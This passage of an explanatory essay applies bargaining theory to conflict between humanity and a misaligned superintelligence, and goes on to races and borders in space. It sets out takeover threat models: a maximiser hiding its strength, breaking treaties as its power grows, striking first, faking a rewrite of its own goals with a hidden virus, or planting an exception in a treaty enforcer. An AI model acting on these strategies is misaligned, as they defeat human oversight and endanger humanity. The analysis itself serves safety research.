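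His example of private information is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. If the Russian figure was 95%, the two estimates totalled 145%, and no treaty could have satisfied both sides unless they expected war to destroy at least 31% of what was at stake. Japan had good intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved, but telling the Russians would not have helped, because they would have had no reason to believe it and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. A maximiser that had found a flaw in humanity's defences would be in the same position, since people would repair the flaw as soon as they heard of it.

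Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes the choice that this leaves to whoever makes the offer. A generous offer is safer but gives more away. Suppose the friendly side thinks the maximiser is equally likely to have a 50% or a 90% chance of winning, and that war would destroy 20% of the universe. The weaker maximiser would accept 40% of the universe, but the stronger one would hold out for 72%. The friendly side can expect:

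- from offering 72%: 28% for certain
- from offering 40%: 60% if the maximiser is weak, and a war worth 8% if it is strong, for an average of 34%

If the friendly side's utility is linear, it makes the low offer and accepts an even chance of war. The strong maximiser cannot prevent this by saying it is strong, because a weak one would say the same. A friendly side that wanted only one galaxy would offer 72% straight away.

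### How well people could judge an AI's strength

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this theory to AIs with roughly human-level abilities. He leaves out much stronger systems because bargaining models don't apply when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, as people are when they step on anthills. He expects humans and roughly human-level AIs to disagree more often than human enemies do about who would win.

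States that go to war have often fought before, with weapons that both understand, but nobody has fought a war against AIs, and a test score can't be converted into a chance of victory. Biological and chemical weapons might do nothing to a machine, and a struggle over computer networks would have few precedents. Developers do not write an AI's plans line by line, so they know little about how it would fight. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Goldstein adds that some people will refuse to believe an AI could be more than a tool. They will put humanity's chance of victory at 100% and see no reason to bargain.

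His remedies include better measurements of AI abilities, war games that involve AIs, and more research into how AIs reach their decisions. These would help most with an AI that had no chance to hide what it could do.

### From 50% to 99%

Better information would not solve the commitment problem. Suppose the friendly side and the maximiser are equally strong today, everyone knows it, and war would destroy 20% of the universe. Each side can expect to get 40% of the universe by fighting, so both gain by signing a treaty to split it evenly. But the maximiser goes on improving until it would win a war 99% of the time. It can then expect 0.99 × 0.8 = 79.2% of the universe from war, compared with 50% under the treaty, so it breaks the treaty.

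| Maximiser's later chance of winning | Least it would then accept | Most it would leave the friendly side | Would it keep an even split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 60% | yes |
| 60% | 48% | 52% | yes |
| 75% | 60% | 40% | no |
| 90% | 72% | 28% | no |
| 99% | 79.2% | 20.8% | no |

The friendly side can predict this. It can expect at most 20.8% if it waits, but 40% if it fights now. It therefore attacks at once, although both sides would have preferred a lasting even split. Because the maximiser expects this attack, it might attack first.

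The maximiser could not secure peace by giving up more today if the two sides hold only the solar system. It could offer the friendly side everything they both now hold, plus 20.8% of the rest later. That would match the 40% the friendly side expects from war only if the two sides' current holdings were about 24% of everything there will ever be to divide. The solar system is 5 × 10^-22 of that total.

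If war destroys a fraction *d* of the universe, this friendly side prefers to fight now whenever the maximiser's chance of winning will rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). At 20% destruction, that is 25 percentage points. If the maximiser's chance will rise from 50% to 99%, war would have to destroy about a third of the universe to deter the friendly side from attacking first. These figures assume that the maximiser would later concede as much as it could without making peace worse for itself than war. If it conceded less, a smaller rise would be enough to cause war. For the maximiser to keep to the original even split after its chance rose to 99%, war would have to destroy almost half the universe.

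Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI's power to rise. AI systems have improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power, they have sometimes gained abilities suddenly, and they may eventually improve themselves. He cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, which would make sudden jumps the most dangerous. Powell likewise finds large, rapid shifts behind several kinds of commitment problem. But slow growth may protect a treaty over the universe less than it protects ordinary treaties, because nearly all of what the treaty divides lies in the future. In the example, the friendly side expects to end up with at most 20.8% whether the rise takes a week or a century. A slow rise would still give it time to find allies or to build something that could hold the maximiser to its word.

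Some concessions would shift power. If humans let an AI improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger in the next negotiation, and if it accepts an off-switch, it becomes weaker. Goldstein compares such disputes to the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage. States may face a similar problem with each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

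A small share is easier to protect than a large one. Even if the maximiser is certain to win a war, it does better to leave the friendly side any share smaller than the fraction that the war would destroy. If a war would delay its departure into space by a year, it would lose about three galaxies by Ord's figure, so it should leave humanity one or two galaxies to avoid the delay. But humanity would have to keep its ability to cause that delay. Once the maximiser's probes are on their way, people on Earth can no longer delay them, and the maximiser has no reason to keep the deal.

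### Striking first

A treaty can also fail when neither side is growing. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who is betrayed dies and cannot retaliate.

Fearon shows that peace can hold without an outside enforcer only if the advantage of striking first is no larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, measured as fractions of the prize. The advantage is the difference between a side's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if the other side does. Suppose the maximiser would win 70% of the time by striking first and 30% of the time if the friendly side struck first, and each would lose 10% of the prize by fighting. The advantage is then 40%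 and the combined losses are 20%, so under any treaty at least one side would gain from a surprise attack. Fearon doubts that this has often been enough to cause a war between states. Even in 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, they did not conclude that no peaceful settlement could hold. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. An AI that could disable its opponents within minutes might be closer than any state has been to Fearon's example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to kill the other by stealth.

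Goldstein also worries about how far a war would go once it had begun. In his example, each side can fight a limited war or a total one:

| | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| You fight a limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| You fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Holding back is better only if you think the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have often settled on obvious limits without discussing them, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. Goldstein argues that AIs may have no cities or civilians of their own, so the two sides could not agree to spare each other's. He suggests creating limits deliberately, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. Fearon thinks rational states could solve this kind of coordination problem just by talking. He is probably right where two AIs can describe a boundary precisely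 and both want it, but they would still need a way to notice when one of them had crossed it.

### Whether an AI would rather negotiate

Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI start-up Mechanize, is more optimistic. He argues that an AI whose goals conflict with ours would probably negotiate, because conflict usually leaves both parties worse off than a settlement. He sees no good reason to expect private information, commitment problems or indivisible goods to prevent a settlement. He still puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5% if transformative AI arrives this century.

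His critics concede the most to him on indivisible goods. Unlike Jerusalem, galaxies are not hard to share. Powell argues that agreement is possible even when the prize is truly indivisible, and that the real difficulty is commitment. For example, if two equal sides each expect to get 40% of the prize's value from war, they could toss a coin for the whole prize and expect 50% each, but the loser would then have to hand it over peacefully.

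Private information is harder to dismiss. An AI could demonstrate its strength, but the most convincing demonstrations might do serious harm or give away the advantage they were meant to prove. On commitment, the critics reply that an AI that keeps growing will find it easier and easier to defeat humanity, so it will have less and less to lose by breaking its promise. People might protect themselves with a dead man's switch, a device that destroys something the AI needs if they stop resetting it, but the switch would have to keep working even after the AI had studied it for years.

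The critics also object that a negotiated settlement might be bad for humans. Humans can demand at most what the AI would lose by killing them, which may be less than they need to live on. Eight billion people living as densely as in Bangladesh would cover about 4% of Earth's land, not counting farmland. That area is tiny compared with a galaxy, but the AI would have to give it up at the very start, while it is still building its industry.

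### Trading with a superintelligence or being robbed by it

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks what would happen if humans had no treaty to rely on. A superintelligence places no value on human welfare and wants to make paperclips, which takes zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and would rather steal it if the theft has no later consequences. Thompson then weakens humanity's position step by step.

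At first, humans can still punish theft, for example by limiting the AI's electricity or computing power, but they will do so only if punishment costs them less than the theft. If the AI could steal zinc worth $10 million and punishment would cost $6 million, the threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc. If punishment would cost $12 million, humans will let the theft go, and since the AI knows this, it steals.

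Now suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but humans can move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. The local AI could steal 10 tonnes of zinc this year, but people would then leave and it would get only 2 tonnes a year. Or it could take 6 tonnes every year, leaving people enough that they stay. Taking 6 tonnes gives it 4 fewer this year and 4 more in each later year. Thompson's formula implies that it will show restraint if a tonne next year is worth at least half as much to it as a tonne today.

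If one AI controls everything, humans have nowhere to flee. But people who have lost everything will not bother to produce much more, so the AI taxes them rather than taking it all. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient enough for this. He also thinks it might bind itself to a fixed tax rate, as some kings limited their own powers so that their subjects would invest more.

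In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Humans can then produce just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to steal, and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. Thompson borrows this idea from research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If a purchase is worth 5 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 4, it will pay in advance as long as it values zinc delivered later at least 80% as much as zinc delivered now. Otherwise it ignores them. Humans keep their promise because the AI would otherwise seize the little they have, although Thompson does not count the work they would save by breaking the promise.

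He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, cannot flee, and face an AI that is impatient. But all four cases also assume that the AI cannot get more zinc by using the humans' land, energy and atoms for something else. Suppose it could replace the humans with machines that produced 7 tonnes a year. It would then get 10 tonnes in the first year and 7 in every later year by killing them, compared with 6 a year from taxing them. A more patient AI would have even more reason to replace them, so patience would not save them.

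Thompson answers in a footnote that even an AI that is better at everything might leave simple work to humans because of comparative advantage. The replacement of horses by machines is a strong reason to doubt that this would last. He also suggests that humans could bribe an AI that needs nothing from them to do less damage, but they would have to own something it wanted and could not take. His model is most convincing for a period when AIs still depend on human industry. Even then, it gives humans only wages, or whatever the tax leaves them, and no claim on the galaxies.

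### Programs that read each other's code

Two AIs might avoid the commitment problem in a way that states cannot, by reading each other's programs before they agree. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player gets 3 paperclips if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5. Now each player submits a program that can read the other's before choosing. A simple program might use the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who changes one line to betray the other gets only 1, because the programs no longer match and the other program defects too.

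This rule works even if the players meet only once, but it is too strict, because two programs that both follow it would defect against each other if their code differed slightly. A more flexible program could look for a proof that the other will cooperate, though each would have to be simple enough for the other to analyse.

Such an agreement can protect a share of the universe only if each side is running the program it shows and cannot change it afterwards. Each side must also be unable to act through any program the other has not read. Otherwise, a maximiser could show a program that would keep the agreement, then use a second machine to break it.

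Humans have no program to show, so they would need a friendly AI to make the agreement for them. Today's AIs would also be hard to read, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an AI which wanted others to trust it might redesign itself to make its goals easier to verify. They also imagine a group of AIs submitting their code to a program that reveals their utility functions and nothing else. The AIs would all have to trust that program, and someone would still have to watch for AIs whose code had not been submitted.

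### A successor that enforces the treaty

The treaty in Shulman's 2010 example relied instead on new agents that both sides would build to enforce it. The maximiser could then grow as strong as it liked relative to the friendly side, so long as it did not outgrow these enforcers. In the example with an even split, the maximiser would keep the treaty if its chance of defeating the enforcers and the friendly side together stayed below 62.5%, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

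A fictional scenario set in 2027 shows how hard it might be to get that far. Two misaligned AIs have gained control of weapons and give themselves a 10% chance of taking over the world. They make a deal with an aligned AI to take three quarters of space between them and leave Earth alone. The three then design a new AI to enforce the deal. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough suitable ones takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. They hope that no more than 5% of the total is hidden. Either side could wreck the deal during this period.

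Even the AIs in the story are not entirely sure they have built the right goals into the enforcer. An enforcer also protects only those who understood what they were building. Some governments that trust the misaligned AIs believe they are signing an ordinary arms-control treaty, and the new order later overthrows them.

Humans who negotiate without a friendly AI face a serious problem, because the maximiser might write most of the enforcer's design and could hide an exception in it. As with Soares's boxed AI, people able to rule this out might not need a treaty at all, unless they were asking for something very modest. The friendly side would also have to finish the enforcer before the maximiser became strong enough to do without a deal. Until the enforcer is finished, waiting still favours one side.

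### An AI that rewrites its own goals

Miller and colleagues consider an AI that makes its promise credible by changing what it wants. In their story, programmers discover that their paperclip maximiser has reached human-level intelligence. The AI considers promising to look after the programmers, but realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared being turned off, and that they would probably guess this. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. When it becomes far stronger than the programmers, it no longer wants to betray them.

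A maximiser that changes its own goal will normally make fewer paperclips, but it can expect to make more if other agents respond to the goal itself. Suppose the programmers would give an unmodified maximiser a 10% chance of survival, but a 90% chance if it had made itself want to give humanity half the universe. The maximiser would then expect to make 10% of the possible paperclips if it kept its original goal, and 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% if it changed it.

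Miller and colleagues set three conditions for an AI to change its own goals. The AI must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. An AI that quickly becomes the most powerful agent does not meet the second condition, so it keeps its goals as they are. Humanity could therefore rely on such a change only while the maximiser still needed something from people. However, an AI that expects to meet equals in space might still treat life on Earth well as a signal to them.

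The maximiser would do better still if it could fake the change. It might really change its goals but first hide a virus that would later restore the old ones. The AI in the story cannot rule out that it did this and then erased the memory. It searches itself for the virus and briefly considers suicide in case it turns back into a pure maximiser. Humans who relied on its new goals would have the same worry and be worse at searching for the virus.

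A sincere change might not last either. In another example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its goals to give equal weight to both products. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new standards, the extra thumbtacks more than make up for the lost paperclips, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up trying to rid the universe of paperclips. Humanity could lose its share of the universe in the same way. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could protect itself by refusing any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But the maximiser's original goal was to make paperclips, so humanity would need it to refuse changes that threatened humanity's share instead.

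An AI that can make its promises credible can also make its demands credible. For example, two agents might have to divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. If one has visibly changed itself so that it cannot accept less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. If both have done this, they get nothing. In the even match described above, the friendly side would accept 41% of the universe rather than fight for an expected 40%, so a maximiser that had made itself unable to accept less than 59% would get 59%.

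Miller and colleagues give a reason why a maximiser might not make itself honest, even if honesty would let both sides agree on who would win a war. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will destroy the castle if it knows the castle is weak, leave if it knows the castle is strong, and raid only the fields if it cannot tell. If the AI can lie, the attacker won't believe what it says about the castle and will raid the fields every time. If the AI cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the crops are worth 10 and the castle 100, the AI loses 10 every time if it can lie and an average of 50 if it can't.

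### Deals with present-day models

Developers could also try making deals with the AI models they already have. A developer might promise to preserve a model, or to give money to a cause the model chose, in return for an honest account of any goals its training was not meant to produce. The developer holds nearly all the power in such a deal, so the model has to rely on the developer's promise. By keeping that promise, the developer could give later models some reason to trust similar offers. Goldstein suggests giving AIs property and contract rights so that they have more to gain from peaceful trade. Such rights might also let a court enforce a developer's promise.

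Deals of this kind might reveal dangerous goals early, but they would be poor evidence of what a superintelligence would do. A model that kept all of its 1,000 agreements would have done so while its developer could still retrain it or turn it off, and perhaps only because its training had rewarded it for keeping agreements. A maximiser with a 99% chance of winning a war would be under no such control, and keeping the deal would mean giving up half the universe.

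## Whether a share of space could be claimed and held

A treaty could give humanity a tenth of the reachable universe, but nobody has visited those galaxies. The friendly agent would still have to send probes there, arrive before anyone else, and keep what it had taken. It also wants to do more than expand, and a civilisation that stops to build homes might seem bound to lose the race to one that keeps expanding.

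### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a civilisation that cares about welfare need not lose the race for space to one that cares only about spreading. He imagined two civilisations that start near each other and begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as they can. Shulman's solution is for the Eudaimonians to expand at nearly full speed until their probes have reached the most distant galaxies, and only then turn to welfare. Each side would then get about half the universe. If nothing went to waste, that could be half as good as a universe that belonged to the Eudaimonians alone.

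The fastest way to spread is probably with self-replicating probes, machines that land, build factories from local material and launch copies of themselves. Each probe needs an AI to run it, maps of the sky and a library of technology, which together might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman suggests that instructions to create welfare later might add only one part in a billion to that data. The data would be a small part of the probe's mass, so he thinks the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind and arrive about four days later. Meteorites and uneven gaps between stars would affect arrival times more than the instructions would. A probe could also travel without the instructions and obey orders that followed behind the frontier.

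A paperclip maximiser is not a Locust either. It must eventually stop expanding to make paperclips, and it too would do best to delay this. Caring about something other than speed therefore does not put the friendly agent at a disadvantage against it. The friendly agent would be at a disadvantage only if it started with fewer resources or refused to do something that would help it launch sooner, such as taking Earth apart.

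### How far a small lead goes

Suppose two civilisations start 10 light years apart and launch at the same moment, and each galaxy goes to whoever arrives first. If their speeds are equal, the border between them is a flat plane and each gets half the universe. If one side is slower by a fraction *e*, the border is a sphere around it with a radius of about 10/(2*e*) light years, and it gets only the galaxies inside. The table uses Ord's radius of 16.5 billion light years for the reachable universe, measures distances at today's scale, and leaves out luck.

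| How much slower | Radius of the slower side's sphere | Slower side's share of the universe |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 5 trillion light years | 49.9% |
| One part in 10 billion | 50 billion light years | 43.8% |
| One part in a billion | 5 billion light years | 2.8% |
| One part in 100 million | 500 million light years | 0.003%, or about 560,000 galaxies |
| One part in a million | 5 million light years | less than one average galaxy |

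Shulman's penalty of one trillionth does the Eudaimonians almost no harm here, but they would lose nearly everything if it were a thousand times larger. They are safe only because the universe they can reach is finite. If it were infinite, the faster side would eventually surround the slower one, however small the difference in speed.

The friendly agent and the maximiser would probably start closer together than 10 light years. If one began near the Sun and the other near Neptune, about four light hours away, and one side were a trillionth slower, the same formula would leave that side only 53,000 galaxies. But luck would matter far more than the formula, because the slower side would be only four days late after 10 billion light years. If its journey times varied by years or centuries, the two sides would have nearly equal chances of reaching each distant galaxy first.

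A head start gives only a limited advantage if the other side has faster probes. If one side leaves a year early at 99% of the speed of light, and the other follows at 99.9%, the second overtakes it after 110 light years. Even with a head start of a million years, the first side would stay ahead for only 110 million light years, a distance that takes in about 6,000 galaxies. But if both sides travel at exactly the same speed from the same place, the one that leaves first gets everything.

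### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) reached a gloomier conclusion than Shulman. In his model, settlers land in a star system, build up their industry, and launch probes, or "seeds", towards other systems. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system, so it goes to whoever lands first. Settlers have different values, and each colony chooses its own strategy. Colonies that put more into speed get further ahead, and their descendants settle the next systems. After enough generations, everybody at the frontier descends from settlers who put speed first. On average, only one of the seeds a frontier colony launches survives to start another colony.

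Settlers who fall behind still have their ancestors' priorities, so they hurry after the frontier rather than stay to build something lasting. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. The Eudaimonians would struggle to compete with such settlers if they kept anything back for later, and they might lose their interest in welfare along the way.

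The argument from selection needs many generations. If seeds hop 10 light years at a time, they need 1.65 billion hops to get from Earth to the edge of the reachable universe. But Armstrong and Sandberg showed that a civilisation could aim probes at every reachable galaxy directly from the solar system. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, suggests that probes might stop to refuel about every 326 million light years, the typical width of the great voids between galaxies, which would mean about fifty hops. Either way, selection would have few generations in which to work. Selection also needs differences between probes, and Shulman points out that a probe can compare several copies of its program and correct the errors, which living things cannot do nearly as well.

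The other assumption is that nobody coordinates. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) says our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If only two agents leave Earth and each controls all its own probes, they have far fewer competitors to restrain than Hanson's settlers do. In a 1998 email exchange, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would then apply only at the borders between regions. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model.

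Hanson also commented on Shulman's argument. He agreed that a side with a large part of the first frontier could end up with a large part of whatever was left unburned, if it was patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else until the race was over. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

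### How much the race would use up

Even a patient side could lose most of what it wanted if the race itself used up the universe. A simple model shows how this might happen. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. They divide the second galaxy in proportion to the resources they spend on the competition. If player A spends *a* and player B spends *b*, A ends up with

0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

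If each player responds as well as it can to the other's spending, each spends a quarter of a galaxy on the race. They then split the second galaxy evenly, which they could have done without spending anything. Each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of 1, so the race uses up a quarter of the total.

Extra resources soon stop adding much speed. Sandberg assumes that a civilisation can turn matter completely into energy. If it makes a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and uses the rest to launch them, their speed is √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. Using half the mass as fuel gives 87% of light speed, using 90% gives 99.5%, and using 99% gives 99.995%. Dust, gas and radiation in space also limit how fast a probe can go without falling apart. By his figures, the mass of one solar system could send more than 5 million kilograms of probes to each of 10^22 stars at 96% of light speed.

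Sandberg therefore expects the race to use up only a very small part of what the racers could reach, except when rivals' probes are already as fast as they can be. Each rival might then keep launching more probes for extra chances to win. Shulman adds that the incentive to burn resources weakens as the universe fills up, and disappears when there are no more galaxies to reach. Before then, the racers could still burn a lot if probes have to travel in stages and each newly settled galaxy becomes fuel for the next stage.

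Sandberg's result is less comforting for a weak friendly agent. When two groups start from the same place at the same time, the one with more resources can send the same probes to the same targets slightly faster, so it always arrives first. A friendly agent with 10% of the solar system might therefore get none of the distant galaxies in an open race, although it could have bargained for a tenth of them. It would do better if both sides had already reached the highest practical speed. It could also put all its energy into a few very fast probes and keep their targets secret, because the maximiser could outrun them if it knew where they were going. This strategy would suit people who wanted only twenty galaxies and did not mind which ones they got.

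### Whether defence beats attack

An agent that claimed a galaxy would then have to hold it. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines a war between two civilisations, one controlling the Milky Way and the other the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. Each uses the energy of all its galaxy's stars and has nothing useful left to invent. Millidge concludes that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender, probably more than the conquered galaxy would be worth. He warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about details.

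Rob Wiblin (2026), who presents the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, goes through the three weapons in Millidge's analysis:

- **Lasers.** A whole galaxy of stars might power a beam of 10^35 watts, enough to blow Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. The beam arrives without warning, but the attacker aims it at where the target was 2.5 million years ago, and it takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but would almost certainly miss a habitat that changes course at random.
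- **Projectiles.** An object moving at 90% of light speed needs no explosives, and it can steer towards a moving target. But a defender who saw the launch would have about 280,000 years to prepare. A projectile one light year from Earth would miss if somebody pushed it sideways by a fifth of a metre per second and it failed to steer back. This takes far less energy than launching it did.
- **Invasion ships.** These have to slow down, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. They would then face a defender with a galaxy's worth of industry close by.

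An invasion is even harder because the ships must carry and accelerate the fuel they need to slow down, as Millidge explains in a blog extract, *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). By Sandberg's formula, a ship that brakes from 87% of light speed needs a launch mass 3.7 times its payload if its engine turns matter perfectly into light, or about 64,000 times its payload with a fusion engine. Settlers bound for an empty galaxy also need this fuel, but they face no defenders when they arrive.

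Wiblin concludes that a maximiser would make more paperclips by staying in its own galaxy than by invading its neighbours. A maximiser with billions of galaxies could probably overwhelm a single human one, but it would still lose paperclips if the war used up more resources than that galaxy contained. Sandberg adds that a defender could destroy its own resources rather than surrender them, so the invader would use up its ships and gain nothing.

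The argument assumes that the attacker wants resources, but Millidge mentions attackers that hate the defender, and a maximiser might also attack if it feared that humanity would one day attack first. Some physical possibilities would also change the result. Readers of Wiblin's analysis suggest that an attacker could use light sails, which slow down without exhaust, or send so many projectiles that some got through. If anyone could trigger a vacuum collapse, a hypothetical chain reaction that would destroy everything it reached, no defence would help. A maximiser would not want a collapse, because it would lose its paperclips too, but it might still threaten one.

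Millidge's result also applies only to mature civilisations that have prepared for war. Wiblin advises them to take the hydrogen out of their stars and spread it among billions of habitats on shifting orbits. People who wanted to live on planets under a natural sun would be much easier to hit. Near Earth, the attacker may even have the advantage, because satellites there have nowhere to hide, no fortifications and no supplies close by. A friendly agent therefore cannot count on defence until it has thoroughly settled at least one galaxy, long after the maximiser's best chance to attack.

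If defence beats offence once both sides are established, the first division of space could be permanent. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that owners might then hold their star systems indefinitely. They might trade some or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

Shulman suggests that settlers who could not defend their resources could at least use them before an attacker arrived, though they might lose most of the value by doing so. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early can reduce what a civilisation achieves with them by a factor of 10^30, because it can do far more computing with the same energy once the universe has cooled.

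### Borders without police

Neither side could police a border from home. If maximiser probes entered a human galaxy a billion light years away, the news would take at least a billion years to reach Earth, and help would take at least another billion. The defending probes in that galaxy would have to notice the intrusion and respond by themselves. They would need to watch almost everywhere, because a small self-replicating machine that got in unseen could build an army from local material.

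Sandberg warns that the parties would lose the ability to enforce coordination over such distances, and that there could be enormous waste if they had not set good ground rules before losing contact. Both sides would therefore have to agree on the borders before launch and build the rules into every probe. If they had created a joint successor to enforce their treaty, each expedition could carry a copy of that successor.

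The expansion of the universe would eventually make some borders impossible to cross. Gravity holds galaxies together in groups and clusters, but the space between clusters keeps growing. After about 100 billion years, nothing that leaves one cluster will ever reach another. A friendly agent with a cluster to itself would then be safe from any maximiser outside it, but one that shared a cluster with the maximiser would have to defend its border for as long as both lasted. Borders should therefore run through the empty regions between clusters where possible. A small human share would be safer as one whole cluster than as the same number of galaxies scattered across the maximiser's territory.

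### Direction, distance and date

The two sides could divide space by direction, so that each took a cone with its point at Earth and sent no probes into the other's. They could also divide it by distance, with humanity taking everything inside a sphere around Earth and the maximiser everything outside it. The table gives the size of the cone or sphere for various human shares, assuming galaxies are evenly spread.

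| Humanity's share | Angle from the centre of the cone to its edge | Radius of the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 90° | 13.1 billion light years |
| 10% | 37° | 7.7 billion light years |
| 1% | 11.5° | 3.6 billion light years |
| One millionth | 0.11° | 165 million light years |

Dividing space by direction lets both sides check compliance early. A probe that sets off the wrong way breaks the treaty from its first day, when the other side may still be close enough to stop it. Neither side has to cross the other's territory or wait for the other to move. But all the cones meet at Earth, so the parties would need a separate rule for the solar system and the Milky Way.

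Giving humans the nearer galaxies suits people who want to visit their galaxies or talk to whoever lives there, since a traveller to the farthest reachable galaxies could never come back. It suits the maximiser less well. The maximiser does not care where its paperclips are, but nearby galaxies are useful for reaching distant ones. Sandberg calculates that a probe launched at half the speed of light would get 86% farther if it stopped to refuel every billion years, and so could reach more than six times the volume. The difference is much smaller for probes close to light speed. The treaty might have to let the maximiser's probes refuel on human territory, where they would be well placed to attack.

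A third option is to divide the universe by date. One online proposal would have people make an agreement in advance with an AI that partly shared their goals. Under the agreement, at least a small population would regain Earth in about 2100, the solar system in about 3000, and the Milky Way in about the year 150,000. The AI could use all three while it was growing fastest and give them up when it had plenty of other territory. By the last date, its probes would have had time to reach the far side of the Milky Way and report back.

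People would hold nothing while they waited, which makes the commitment problem severe. The proposed solution is to build the promise into the AI's values during training, so it depends on the same kind of concern for humans that Christiano hopes for. The terms would also have to specify the condition of the territory. Otherwise, people could regain an Earth without oceans, or a galaxy whose stars had already been turned into paperclips.

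### The early price of Earth

Humanity would want to keep Earth more than any other part of its share, but the maximiser might at first find Earth the hardest part to leave alone. Earth's mass is only about 3 parts in 10^27 of the mass of the stars in the reachable universe. But when the maximiser takes over, nearly all its factories, computers and power stations are on Earth, and everything it will ever own depends on how fast they grow.

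The need to keep Earth cool enough for people limits that growth. Industry that released a hundred times as much heat as humanity's energy use does now would warm the planet by about 0.7°C. An AI that started at today's level and doubled its energy use every month would reach that level in seven months, and after ten months the warming would be about 7°C. To keep people alive, the AI would have to slow down or move its industry into space before it was ready.

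The AI does not need Earth's material to reach the stars. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines take Mercury apart over 31 years to build solar collectors. They move most of the material in the last four years, because the energy from each collector helps to build the next. But the AI would still have to launch the first machines from Earth, and the finished collectors would block Earth's sunlight unless it left a gap.

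As Christiano pointed out, the maximiser would care mostly about the time it loses. The 9,500 stars that become unreachable every second contain more than a billion times as much matter as Earth, so even a one-second delay would lose it far more matter than giving up Earth would.

If a rival were close behind, a maximiser that slowed down to protect people might lose the whole universe rather than three galaxies for each year of delay. A treaty that divided the sky by direction would remove most of the pressure to hurry, because neither side could take the other's galaxies by leaving first. The friendly agent could then compensate the maximiser for sparing Earth out of its own share. If it had a tenth of the universe, it could easily give up three galaxies for each year of delay, but if it had been promised only one galaxy, it could not cover even one year.
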